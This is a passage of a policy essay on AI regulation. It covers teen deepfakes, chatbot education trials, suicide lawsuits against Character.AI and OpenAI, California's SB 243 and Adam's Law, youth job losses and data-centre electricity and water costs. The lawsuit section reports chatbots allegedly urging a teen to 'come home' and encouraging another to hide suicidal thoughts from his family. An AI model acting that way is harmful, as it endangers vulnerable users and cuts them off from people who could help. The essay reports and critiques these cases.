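The link between AI and harm is clearest for sexual deepfakes, in which someone uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a classmate into a sexual image. The child-protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in eight teenagers knew someone this had happened to, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. Before AI, faking such pictures took skill and time, but now any pupil with a phone can do it.

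### What children could lose

A rule that kept children away from chatbots altogether would also block uses that may help them learn. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank study, De Simone and colleagues randomly offered secondary pupils in Nigeria a six-week after-school programme in which teachers guided them in using a chatbot. The pupils' test scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time with teachers.

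*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports more mixed results from a trial with nearly a thousand pupils in Turkey. An ordinary chatbot improved pupils' results on practice problems by 48%, but when they later took an exam without it, they scored 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, improved practice results by 127% and largely avoided the loss in the exam. Because the harm depended on the product's design, the trial is a reason to regulate design rather than forbid use.

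### The lawsuits

The pressure for new laws has come mainly from bereaved parents. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, alleging that it had lured him in with addictive features and unsuitable material. According to the office of Senator Padilla, who wrote California's first chatbot law, the suit also claims that the bot encouraged Setzer to "come home" seconds before his death.

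Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit linked to a teenager's suicide. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned, but Google denies any role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the teenager's death. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. Character.AI, which has more than 20 million monthly users, had meanwhile announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots,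 according to the Los Angeles Times (2026).

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general-purpose chatbot, ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with it, and his parents sued that August. According to the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026), another sponsor of the state's chatbot legislation, ChatGPT encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family and mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. That number is hard to interpret because a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times. The claim that ChatGPT encouraged secrecy is more troubling than the count, because parents can't help with something they don't know about.

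*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints filed over two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states accuse OpenAI of telling parents that its products were safe when they weren't, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had filed a similar case in June. One of the private suits, from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026), concerns the death of a 15-year-old. A coordinated proceeding in California now covers many of the earlier private cases.

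Lawsuits can change how companies behave without new legislation. Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle the states' claims about children and social media, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). But a safety law can apply before anyone is hurt, while a lawsuit usually begins after the injury. Garcia's took 15 months to settle.

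### What California requires

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This probably includes some general chatbots as well as those sold as companions. The law exempts customer-service bots, simple voice assistants, and video-game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm. The table follows the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and shows how its successor, Adam's Law, affects each part.

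| Part of SB 243 | What the company must do | Under Adam's Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think it was human | Stays |
| Crisis protocol | Have a published procedure to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service | Stays |
| Known minors | Say that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual encouragement | Ends, with stricter duties to follow |
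| Warning | Tell users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Stays |
| Reports | From July 2027, tell the state's suicide prevention office each year how often it referred users to crisis services, and describe its procedures | Stays |
| Right to sue | Pay anyone injured by a violation their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Stays |

The section on minors applied only when a company knew that a user was under 18, so a company could avoid some duties by not asking. Adam's Law, signed in September 2026 and named after Adam Raine, requires companies to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

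If children are allowed to use the chatbot, its default settings must limit conversations to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and stop it from carrying memories between conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, flattering the child excessively or discouraging the child from confiding in an adult. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

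The new law has weaknesses too. The two-hour limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a child who reaches it can open another company's app. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of the new duties start on 1 July. The old section on minors ends on 1 January, so for six months California's chatbot law will not require that section's break reminders or its measures against sexual content. The crisis protocol will still apply.

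### Federal law and federal proposals

Since 2025 the federal Take It Down Act has made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The removal rule helps pupils when classmates post a deepfake of them online, but not when classmates pass it around on their phones.

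Congress has not yet agreed on a law about chatbots and children. The House passed the KIDS Act 267–117 in June. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the bill would require parental controls for chatbots and "reasonable policies" against certain online harms, while letting states pass stricter laws. Several senators find it too weak and prefer the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a legal duty of care towards children.

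In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved that bill and three others, on parental controls for chatbots, children's privacy and AI toys. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) reports that 75 of the 100 senators supported the Kids Online Safety Act. The privacy bill would limit manipulative chatbot design and ban advertising to minors through chatbots, but the committee removed families' right to sue under it, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The House and Senate would still have to agree on a single text.

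### Whether such rules work

There is very little evidence so far that chatbot rules protect children. SB 243 is less than a year old, and companies don't have to send their first reports until July 2027. Even those reports will be hard to interpret, because if referrals to crisis services double, chatbots may have become better at detecting distress, or more users may be distressed. It would be more useful to repeat tests like Brewster's every year and to compare young people's health in states with and without such laws.

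Age limits on social media have a slightly longer record. Australia banned under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms in December 2025, and within about a month the companies had removed or restricted some 4.7 million accounts. This shows that a rule can make large companies act quickly. But children can open new accounts with a false age or move to other services, and the number of accounts removed or restricted doesn't measure whether children sleep better or feel less lonely. California has now passed a law that requires platforms either to drop features such as infinite scroll for under-16s or to keep them off altogether.

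So the case for these rules rests mostly on the failures that tests and lawsuits have revealed, and on the low cost of fixing some of them. Suppose a rule costs companies $50 million a year. At the usual American value of $10 million per life, preventing five deaths a year would justify that cost, even if the rule did no other good. Nobody has shown that any chatbot law prevents that many deaths, but five a year isn't a very demanding target for a country with tens of millions of teenagers.

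### Privacy, speech and parents

The most serious practical objection is that a company can't treat children differently without finding out which users are children. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects companies to rely on driving licences, passports, facial scans and tracking of users' activity. Adults would have to prove their age too, and a stolen database of passports could harm far more people than the rule protects.

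California tries to limit how much privacy people lose to age checks. Phones and computers will ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then tell each app only which of four age brackets the user is in. That reveals little, but a child who sets up the phone can lie. People who use a chatbot through a web browser may need a facial scan, an identity document or a cryptographic check that reveals only whether they are a minor, because the state's proposed rules don't accept a user's word. A company can avoid checking ages by treating everyone as a child, but its adult users would then have the one-hour limit until it knew they were adults. Age checks would still reduce privacy, but less so if the cryptographic method became standard.

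American law also protects speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argues that the government may pursue people who misuse a means of communication, but may not redesign it for everyone. But in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages, and the judge in Garcia's case refused at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Courts may well accept a requirement for a crisis protocol and reject a ban on certain kinds of flattery. The objection limits which rules the United States can adopt, but it doesn't show that protecting children is unnecessary, and other countries have different constitutions.

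Some teenagers could also lose real help. In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in *JAMA Network Open*, McBain and colleagues found that 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those thought it had helped. They may not have actually improved, and the sample included some adults. But a teenager whose parents are violent may have nobody else to ask. Adam's Law accounts for this by letting chatbots give information about abuse, and by not requiring an alert to a parent when it could put the child in serious danger. The law's greater risk is that companies will exclude minors to avoid nearly all of its duties. Start-ups may be especially likely to do this, although companies with revenue below $500 million don't need audits until 2032.

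Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to one of the Senate bills on the grounds that parents should decide rather than the state, and families do differ in what they think a 15-year-old can handle. Governor Gavin Newsom gave the usual reply when he signed California's laws, saying that "Parents can’t compete" with the engineering and the algorithms, as quoted by Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Adam's Law is a reasonable compromise because the state chooses the starting settings and parents can change them. The strict settings stay in place for children whose parents never link an account, and these may be the children who most need them.

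### Whether the ending matters

None of this evidence depends on whether AI leads to catastrophe or utopia. Contrary to the pointlessness argument, the prospect of an extreme outcome can even make it more valuable to prevent the worst harm, a child's death. A 15-year-old saved by a rule can normally expect to live about 65 more years. If an extreme outcome will come in two years, the rule gives the teenager two more years in a catastrophe, but about 1,400 in Bostrom's utopia. If the two are equally likely, the average is about 700 years, more than ten times the normal figure. Saving the child adds more expected years of life than usual as long as the chance of utopia is above about 5%.

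Only someone nearly certain of catastrophe should value the rule less. If a child saved by the rule would live only two more years, preventing that death is worth $500,000 at $250,000 per year of life, instead of $10 million. The rule that costs $50 million a year would then have to prevent 100 deaths a year, rather than five, to justify its cost. Even then, a cheap measure such as a working crisis protocol could be worth having.

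The timing of a catastrophic or utopian outcome matters more for some parts of the law than for others. If it came at the end of 2028, the time limits and the rules on what chatbots may say to children would have had 18 months to do some good, but the first independent audits of companies already in the market would not be due until January 2029.

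## Lost jobs

Lost jobs make a weaker case for regulation than harms to children, although they could affect far more people. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, cites a survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk, but the Treasury considers the net effect on employment still uncertain. The four questions from earlier have more complicated answers here: whether the harm is real, whether AI causes it, whether a rule would help, and whether the case for regulation holds for both catastrophic and utopian outcomes.

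### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP data to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

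One study found no widespread job losses at the firms it examined. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4% even in the group of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Since 2022, their numbers have fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grown by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore have about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). In July 2025 the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

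Employers have mostly hired fewer of these young workers rather than dismissing those they already had. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, and it doesn't appear where they mainly use it to help them work. Base salaries have hardly changed.

Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of young people are out of work. Some of them may have taken different jobs. Someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop has still lost something, but less than someone who is unemployed.

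It may also explain why other researchers find so little. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. They found no significant increase among recent graduates compared with older graduates and young people without degrees, even after including people who want a job but aren't counted in the official figures.

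The Budget Lab at Yale tracks changes in the mix of occupations across the economy. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations should be shrinking. Brookings reports that the lab's first study found broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In October 2026 the lab still saw no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. These findings don't contradict the ADP figures. If young workers in exposed jobs are, say, 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them lowers total employment by less than 0.4%.

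France shows a similar pattern. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, combined official hiring records with a survey of how firms use AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports the study's finding that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. In the exposed occupations, this amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. But total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

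One reason is that young people in exposed jobs are also leaving less often. Departures from permanent contracts fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. A firm with 100 staff that normally replaces the 20 who leave each year will hire only 15 if only 15 leave, even if it automates no one's work. Part of the fall in hiring may therefore come from workers keeping their jobs because they see few openings elsewhere.

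Statistics Canada found little sign that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, and hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026), from Sweden, attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but finds that younger people are struggling to get work in AI-related fields while employment among older workers rises.

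### Whether AI is the cause

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make firms postpone expansion, and the technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic employ many people in jobs exposed to AI. Two possible causes therefore arrived at nearly the same time and affected many of the same people. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers in these fields are struggling, but think the argument that AI is responsible is flawed. Remote work is another possible cause. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that remote work gives firms less incentive to hire young people.

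Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing occupations that are similar in other ways. The table shows how much lower employment growth was among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed group.

| Adjustment | Shortfall in growth since November 2022 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
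| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of college graduates | 9 |
| All three together | 8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Adjusting for education, however, halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the margin of error ranges from a 19-point shortfall for the exposed jobs to a small advantage for them.

However, adjusting for education could hide some of AI's effect. Language models are especially good at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach. If AI reduces hiring in graduate jobs for that reason, comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates will make its effect look smaller than it is.

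*You’re (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds a comparable decline in government records. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. But hiring dropped immediately, when few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot, so the timing fits interest rates better than it fits AI.

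AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, since neither interest rates nor remote work easily explains why the decline is worst where people use AI to automate tasks. Nobody can say how much, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't present their figures as proof that AI caused the decline. The figures stop in June 2026, so they don't include the effect of the stronger models released since then.

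### Why losing a job is not like being injured

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service checkouts and one person to watch them. If each cashier earned $30,000 a year and the checkouts cost $30,000 a year in total, the shop pays three fewer wages and is $60,000 a year better off. If the three cashiers who leave spend six months out of work and then earn $10,000 a year less than before, together they lose $60,000 in the first year and $30,000 in each later year, which is half of what the shop gains.

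If a shop replaces its cashiers with AI and competition forces it to cut its prices, its customers receive much of the gain. The cashiers' loss is part of how that benefit comes about, as it is for lawyers who lose income when legal advice gets cheaper. By contrast, a chatbot that encourages a child to hide suicidal thoughts does harm without making anything cheaper for anyone. A cashier who loses a job may well suffer more than someone with a broken arm, but most people accept being outcompeted as a risk of working life.

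Customers don't always gain, though. Genre and Parpais describe a survey of some 7,000 French firms, which expect AI to make them more productive over the next three years and to reduce employment moderately, but don't expect their prices to fall significantly. If the firms are right, owners will keep much of the benefit at first. That is a reason to tax profits or encourage competition, but not a good reason to restore the lost jobs.

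### Speed, insurance and bargaining power

Even if displacing workers is normally acceptable, the speed of job losses can be one reason for public action. In an occupation where people work for 35 years, about 3% retire each year, so it can shrink by 3% a year without layoffs if employers hire no beginners. If it shrinks by 20% in a year, about one worker in six loses their job before retirement, and they all look for new work at the same time.

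Even the slower decline shuts out young workers, much as the payroll data show. Kinder imagines a law firm that keeps its partners but hires hardly any of the junior lawyers who would have replaced them. Each firm can save money by leaving its rivals to train beginners, but if they all do this, the profession will run short of experienced people. ProMarket describes a similar worry about the skills and networks that careers depend on. The argument is weaker if AI can soon do the partners' work too.

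Job losses are also hard to insure against. Companies can insure houses because few burn down in the same year, but if AI automated a profession, nearly everyone with a policy would claim at once. The people who felt most at risk would be the most eager to buy a policy, which would drive up the price for everyone else. Public unemployment insurance helps, but Kinder points out that in America it runs out after six months and doesn't cover all workers. Job losses do further damage when they are concentrated in one town.

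AI could also weaken the bargaining power of people who keep their jobs. An employer that could plausibly use AI instead can offer lower pay without replacing anyone. Base salaries show little sign of this so far, so the argument rests mainly on a forecast.

### Six ways to respond

This table lists the six measures people propose most often. The last column matters because the clearest harm so far is to people who don't get hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

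| Measure | How it works | Record | Does it help a graduate nobody hires? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of layoffs | Gives workers time to look for a job while they still have pay | Long; American law has required 60 days' notice of large layoffs since 1988 | No |
| Wage insurance | Pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job | Promising, but mostly for workers who lost jobs to trade | No |
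| Retraining | Teaches skills for another occupation | Weak | Sometimes |
| Tax on automation | Makes it more expensive to replace workers | Almost none | Possibly |
| Limits on automated dismissal | Require a person to decide who loses work | Short | No |
| Universal payments | Give everyone money, with or without a job | Mostly small payments and trials | Yes, if they are large enough |

Wage insurance gives people a reason to accept a worse job quickly instead of holding out for their old salary. Tawil cites research suggesting that it raises the long-term earnings of workers displaced by trade. One American scheme for older workers paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. That would do little for the semiconductor engineer in Kinder's essay, whose income fell from about $200,000 to at most $40,000, because half of his loss is at least $80,000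 a year. A scheme for office workers would need a higher limit, and would then pay the most to people who used to be well off.

Retraining has often had disappointing results. According to Tawil, the benefits of one important American programme faded over time, partly because the skills it taught went out of date. Courses in technical and health subjects seem to raise wages more than courses in sales or services, but technical jobs are among the most exposed to AI. Kinder compares the search for a safe office job to musical chairs with fewer chairs each round. She also doesn't think everyone can become a plumber, since plumbers earn good money partly because there aren't many of them.

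A tax on automation would have to distinguish software that replaces workers from software that makes them more useful, and the same program often does both. It can also be an expensive way to save jobs. In the example of the shop, the tax would have to exceed $60,000 a year to keep the three cashiers, giving up $20,000 a year for each job. Making up each cashier's lost pay would cost the same in the first year and half as much after that. The argument for taxing work less is better, because employers who pay heavy taxes on wages and light taxes on machines may automate even where a person would do the job more cheaply.

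A 2024 EU directive requires a human to make any decision to close the account of someone who works through an online platform, such as a delivery courier. The rule protects couriers from faulty software, but a company may still replace them with delivery robots. Broader limits on dismissal could hurt young people, because employers hire fewer beginners if they can't easily let them go.

Of the six measures, only this last one is clearly a rule on how companies use AI. Required notice of layoffs is ordinary labour law and applies whatever the reason. Wage insurance, retraining and universal payments are social insurance or public spending, and a tax on automation discourages a use of AI without forbidding it. Someone could accept every argument for helping displaced workers and still oppose nearly all regulation of AI. The harm to workers counts against the premise that the interim period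 doesn't matter, but the remedy for most of it is money and services that no AI company has to provide.

### Kinder's case against universal payments

Many people in Silicon Valley would rather send everyone a cheque. Kinder thinks this can't work while the economy still needs human workers. During the pandemic, consultants and programmers could work safely from home, while nurses, grocery clerks and farm labourers had to go in. Kinder expects AI to reverse this, putting the jobs of those who worked from home at greater risk.

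If everyone received a cheque large enough to replace a consultant's six-figure salary, hospital cleaners would have much less reason to keep working. Hospitals would have to offer far higher wages to attract cleaners, and prices would rise as a result. A small cheque would avoid that problem but leave a consultant who lost their job almost as badly off as with no cheque, and just as angry. Kinder concludes that help should go only to people who have lost their work.

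The large cheque is also unaffordable. Paying $100,000 a year to each of roughly 265 million American adults would cost more than $26 trillion, most of the country's annual output.

Defenders of a universal basic income, such as the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, usually propose a minimum income that people keep on top of whatever they earn, not one large enough to replace a consultant's salary. A cleaner who goes to work would therefore always be better off than one who stays at home. Unemployment benefits, by contrast, stop when someone finds a job. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend hadn't reduced overall employment. This is reassuring about small payments, but it is weak evidence about how people would respond to $50,000.

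Another reply is that nobody knows whom to help. Economists with millions of payroll records can't tell which jobs were lost to AI, and a rejected graduate can't prove that AI is doing the work instead. The government could avoid this difficulty by helping everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, but that would leave out graduates who were never hired.

Kinder considers a cheque that is too small and one that is too large, but some amounts in between would also be useful. Her engineer now earns $30,000 to $40,000 as an Uber driver and thinks he would need about $50,000 to get by in most of America. A payment of $12,000 a year would bring him close to that. But giving it to every adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, and most of the money would go to people who hadn't lost anything. Targeted help therefore looks better for now, perhaps with a separate subsidy for firms that hire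 beginners. The case for universal payments would be stronger if machines could also do the cleaning and nursing, and Kinder herself thinks that world would need serious redistribution.

### Three futures of work

Tawil divides forecasters into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The patient expect AI to displace some workers and assist others gradually, over several decades or longer. The excited expect it to create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates.

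Each camp can point to history. Mechanised looms put thousands of hand-weavers out of work, factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity, and Finnish firms that adopted automated machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23%. The patient camp's technical arguments have held up least well. Tawil cites Patel's view that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back, but Patel's forecast has since become much shorter. That camp could still be right that firms change slowly.

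Tawil argues that the case for acting now doesn't depend on knowing which camp is right. He recommends collecting better data and piloting wage insurance and short training programmes, and calls these measures "robust across all scenarios".

Better data passes this test easily. The American government mainly asks businesses whether they use AI, not how much they use it or for what. Tawil supports having the Department of Labor work with AI developers and payroll companies to publish more detail. The figures will give an early warning if the alarmed are right, discourage an expensive overreaction if the patient are right, and help people find the new jobs if the excited are right. If companies won't share the information, a law could require them to. The employment evidence probably supports this reporting requirement better than any other AI regulation, because researchers still can't tell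 how many jobs ChatGPT has affected nearly four years after it appeared.

Wage insurance does less well. Suppose a scheme makes up half of any fall in pay when a displaced worker takes a new job. In the patient future, a million people lose their jobs, and 900,000 of them find work that pays $20,000 a year less. The scheme pays each of those 900,000 people $10,000 a year. In the excited future, most displaced workers soon earn as much as before, and the scheme costs little. In the alarmed future, ten million people lose their jobs and only two million find others. The remaining eight million get nothing, because the scheme covers only people who have found new work.

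So Tawil's claim is true of the data but only partly true of the insurance. The automatic rise in unemployment benefits that Skladany proposes would reach the other eight million and add little to public spending if the people who are alarmed turned out to be wrong. Tawil also wants researchers to agree in advance on the thresholds at which governments should intervene more forcefully.

If a catastrophe or utopia were only a few years away, the measures that help soonest would be preferable, because the eight million people without work would still have rent to pay in the meantime. Cash benefits and layoff notices can help people within months, sooner than a long training course.

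## Harms to communities

A community harm falls on a place or a shared institution, and we miss it if we only add up what each person lost separately. When a town's largest employer closes, workers lose wages, shops lose customers, and a school that depends on local property taxes has to lay off teachers. In a healthy town, a worker who loses a job can sell the house and move, but if a thousand neighbours try to sell in the same year, none of them will get much for their houses.

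AI could harm a community through the data centres built there or by taking away the work its residents depend on. Researchers have measured some effects of data centres, though they disagree about how data centres affect electricity bills. Nobody has yet documented a town losing its main employment to AI, so the best evidence on such job losses comes from the earlier loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports.

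### Electricity bills

Data centres used about 4.5% of America's electricity in 2024 and may use 9–17% by 2030. AI isn't responsible for all of this, since data centres also run video streaming and company databases, but it is a large part of the reason for the recent rush to build them. Higher electricity bills are a borderline community harm, because they could be counted as harms to individual households. But everyone shares the grid, and no household can avoid the increase by its own choices.

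The clearest evidence of a cost comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people in 13 states. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. In a simplified version, every plant is paid the highest accepted bid. If the region needs 100 plants and the highest accepted bid is $50 million, the total is $5 billion. If data centres raise the need to 105 plants and the highest accepted bid rises to $80 million, the total is $8.4 billion. The data centres pay $400 million for their five plants, and everyone else pays $8 billion instead of $5 billion for the same service.

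Utility Dive (2026) reports that existing and expected data centres added $29.4 billion to the cost of PJM's last four auctions, or 46% of the total. Much of this was for data centres not yet built, including $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that Utility Dive says data centres added in the December 2025 auction.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent watchdog, estimates in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that data centres accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour of the wholesale cost of power in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the total. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 a month more if its supplier passed on the full amount. The estimate excludes any effect on the price of the electricity itself, which rose even more, partly because of a winter storm and higher fuel prices.

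In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) mainly blame PJM. They estimate that errors in its planning model will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They may be right about the model, but growing demand can still raise customers' costs through a badly designed auction.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) presents a more serious challenge, finding that data centres slightly lowered household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. A grid has large fixed costs, and new customers help to pay them. If a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If sales grow by a quarter and fixed costs stay the same, 8 cents is enough.

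Companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centres' effect on electricity prices look better than it is. Watten and colleagues tried to correct for this using a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those roads, so the plan helps to predict where data centres went for reasons other than the price of power. The researchers estimate that 10% more data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4%. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor in their main estimate, and it could be related to electricity prices in ways that don't involve data centres.

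*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds the opposite, a price increase, for counties between 1995 and 2020, but the increase disappears when the comparison is limited to counties in the same state. So the older evidence doesn't establish that data centres raise bills. The recent evidence from PJM is stronger, and it doesn't contradict Watten and colleagues, who warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result. Adding customers to a grid lowers prices while it has spare capacity, but raises them once that capacity runs out.

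### Water, noise and money in one county

*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) reports that water costs in Newton County, Georgia, have risen sharply since data-centre construction began, and that rates are forecast to rise by 33% over two years. A household that paid $60 a month would then pay about $80, or $240 more a year. The timing doesn't prove that the data centre caused the whole increase, because a growing county needs new pipes anyway.

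How much residents pay depends heavily on how the utility divides the cost. Imagine a county of 40,000 households that needs a treatment plant costing $8 million a year, solely because of a new data centre. If the utility spreads the cost over all the water it sells, and the data centre uses a tenth of that water, the company pays $800,000 a year and each household pays $180. If the company pays for the whole plant, nobody else's bill changes. Under one proposal in the same paper, a utility could promise to supply developers only after they had added at least as much water capacity as they would use.

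The gain in permanent jobs is small. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places that got a large data centre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. A typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages didn't change, and house prices rose by 2–5%, which is good for owners and bad for renters. If the imaginary county gained 150 jobs, the total cost to households of $7.2 million a year would be $48,000 per job, before counting any taxes the company pays.

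Tax revenue can be the best reason for a community to accept a data centre. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that data centres supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local government revenue in the five places where the industry was most established. But the state also forgoes revenue through its sales-tax exemption for data centres, which cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Brookings.

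Building a data centre also provides work for electricians and builders, but most of it is temporary. Alvarez and colleagues find that the gain in a county's construction employment is larger in the short run than in the long run, as one would expect if crews leave when the building is finished.

There is very little evidence on noise from data centres. Ngata and colleagues measured 28.0 decibels in a neighbourhood about 60 metres from a data centre in Ashburn, Virginia, and 22.3 decibels in one about 3 kilometres away. *Data Centers* (2026) objects that two readings without a documented method can't describe noise even in Ashburn. Neighbours may have good reason to complain about a constant hum, but a council that wants to set a limit should take proper measurements first.

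### Who pays for the grid

Utilities can write special contracts, known as large-load tariffs, for very large customers. Martucci (2026) reports a sharp increase in these contracts since early 2025 in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*. A ramp schedule sets out how quickly the customer's demand will grow. An exit fee covers what the utility would lose if the customer left early. For example, a utility might spend $200 million on a power line for a data centre and expect to pay it off evenly over 20 years. If the data centre closed after five years without paying an exit fee, other customers could owe the remaining $150 million.

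Even with a tariff, households may still bear most of the cost. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled the effect in Texas of building all 371 announced data-center projects by 2030. In their main case, household electricity costs in the high-demand season rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $15 a month for a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month. Charges for power lines accounted for 32% of the increase, and higher wholesale prices for the other 68%. A company that pays for its own connection doesn't cover the increase in wholesale prices.

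In the model, allowing new gas plants beside the data centres cut the increase to 0.92 cents, but people living nearby would then have a gas plant as well as a data centre. Zhou and colleagues assume that every announced project gets built, which is unlikely. Utilities in PJM's region have already lowered their forecasts. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that a planned emergency purchase of power for data centres could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to 630. State consumer advocates and the market monitor then asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

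### Permits and moratoria

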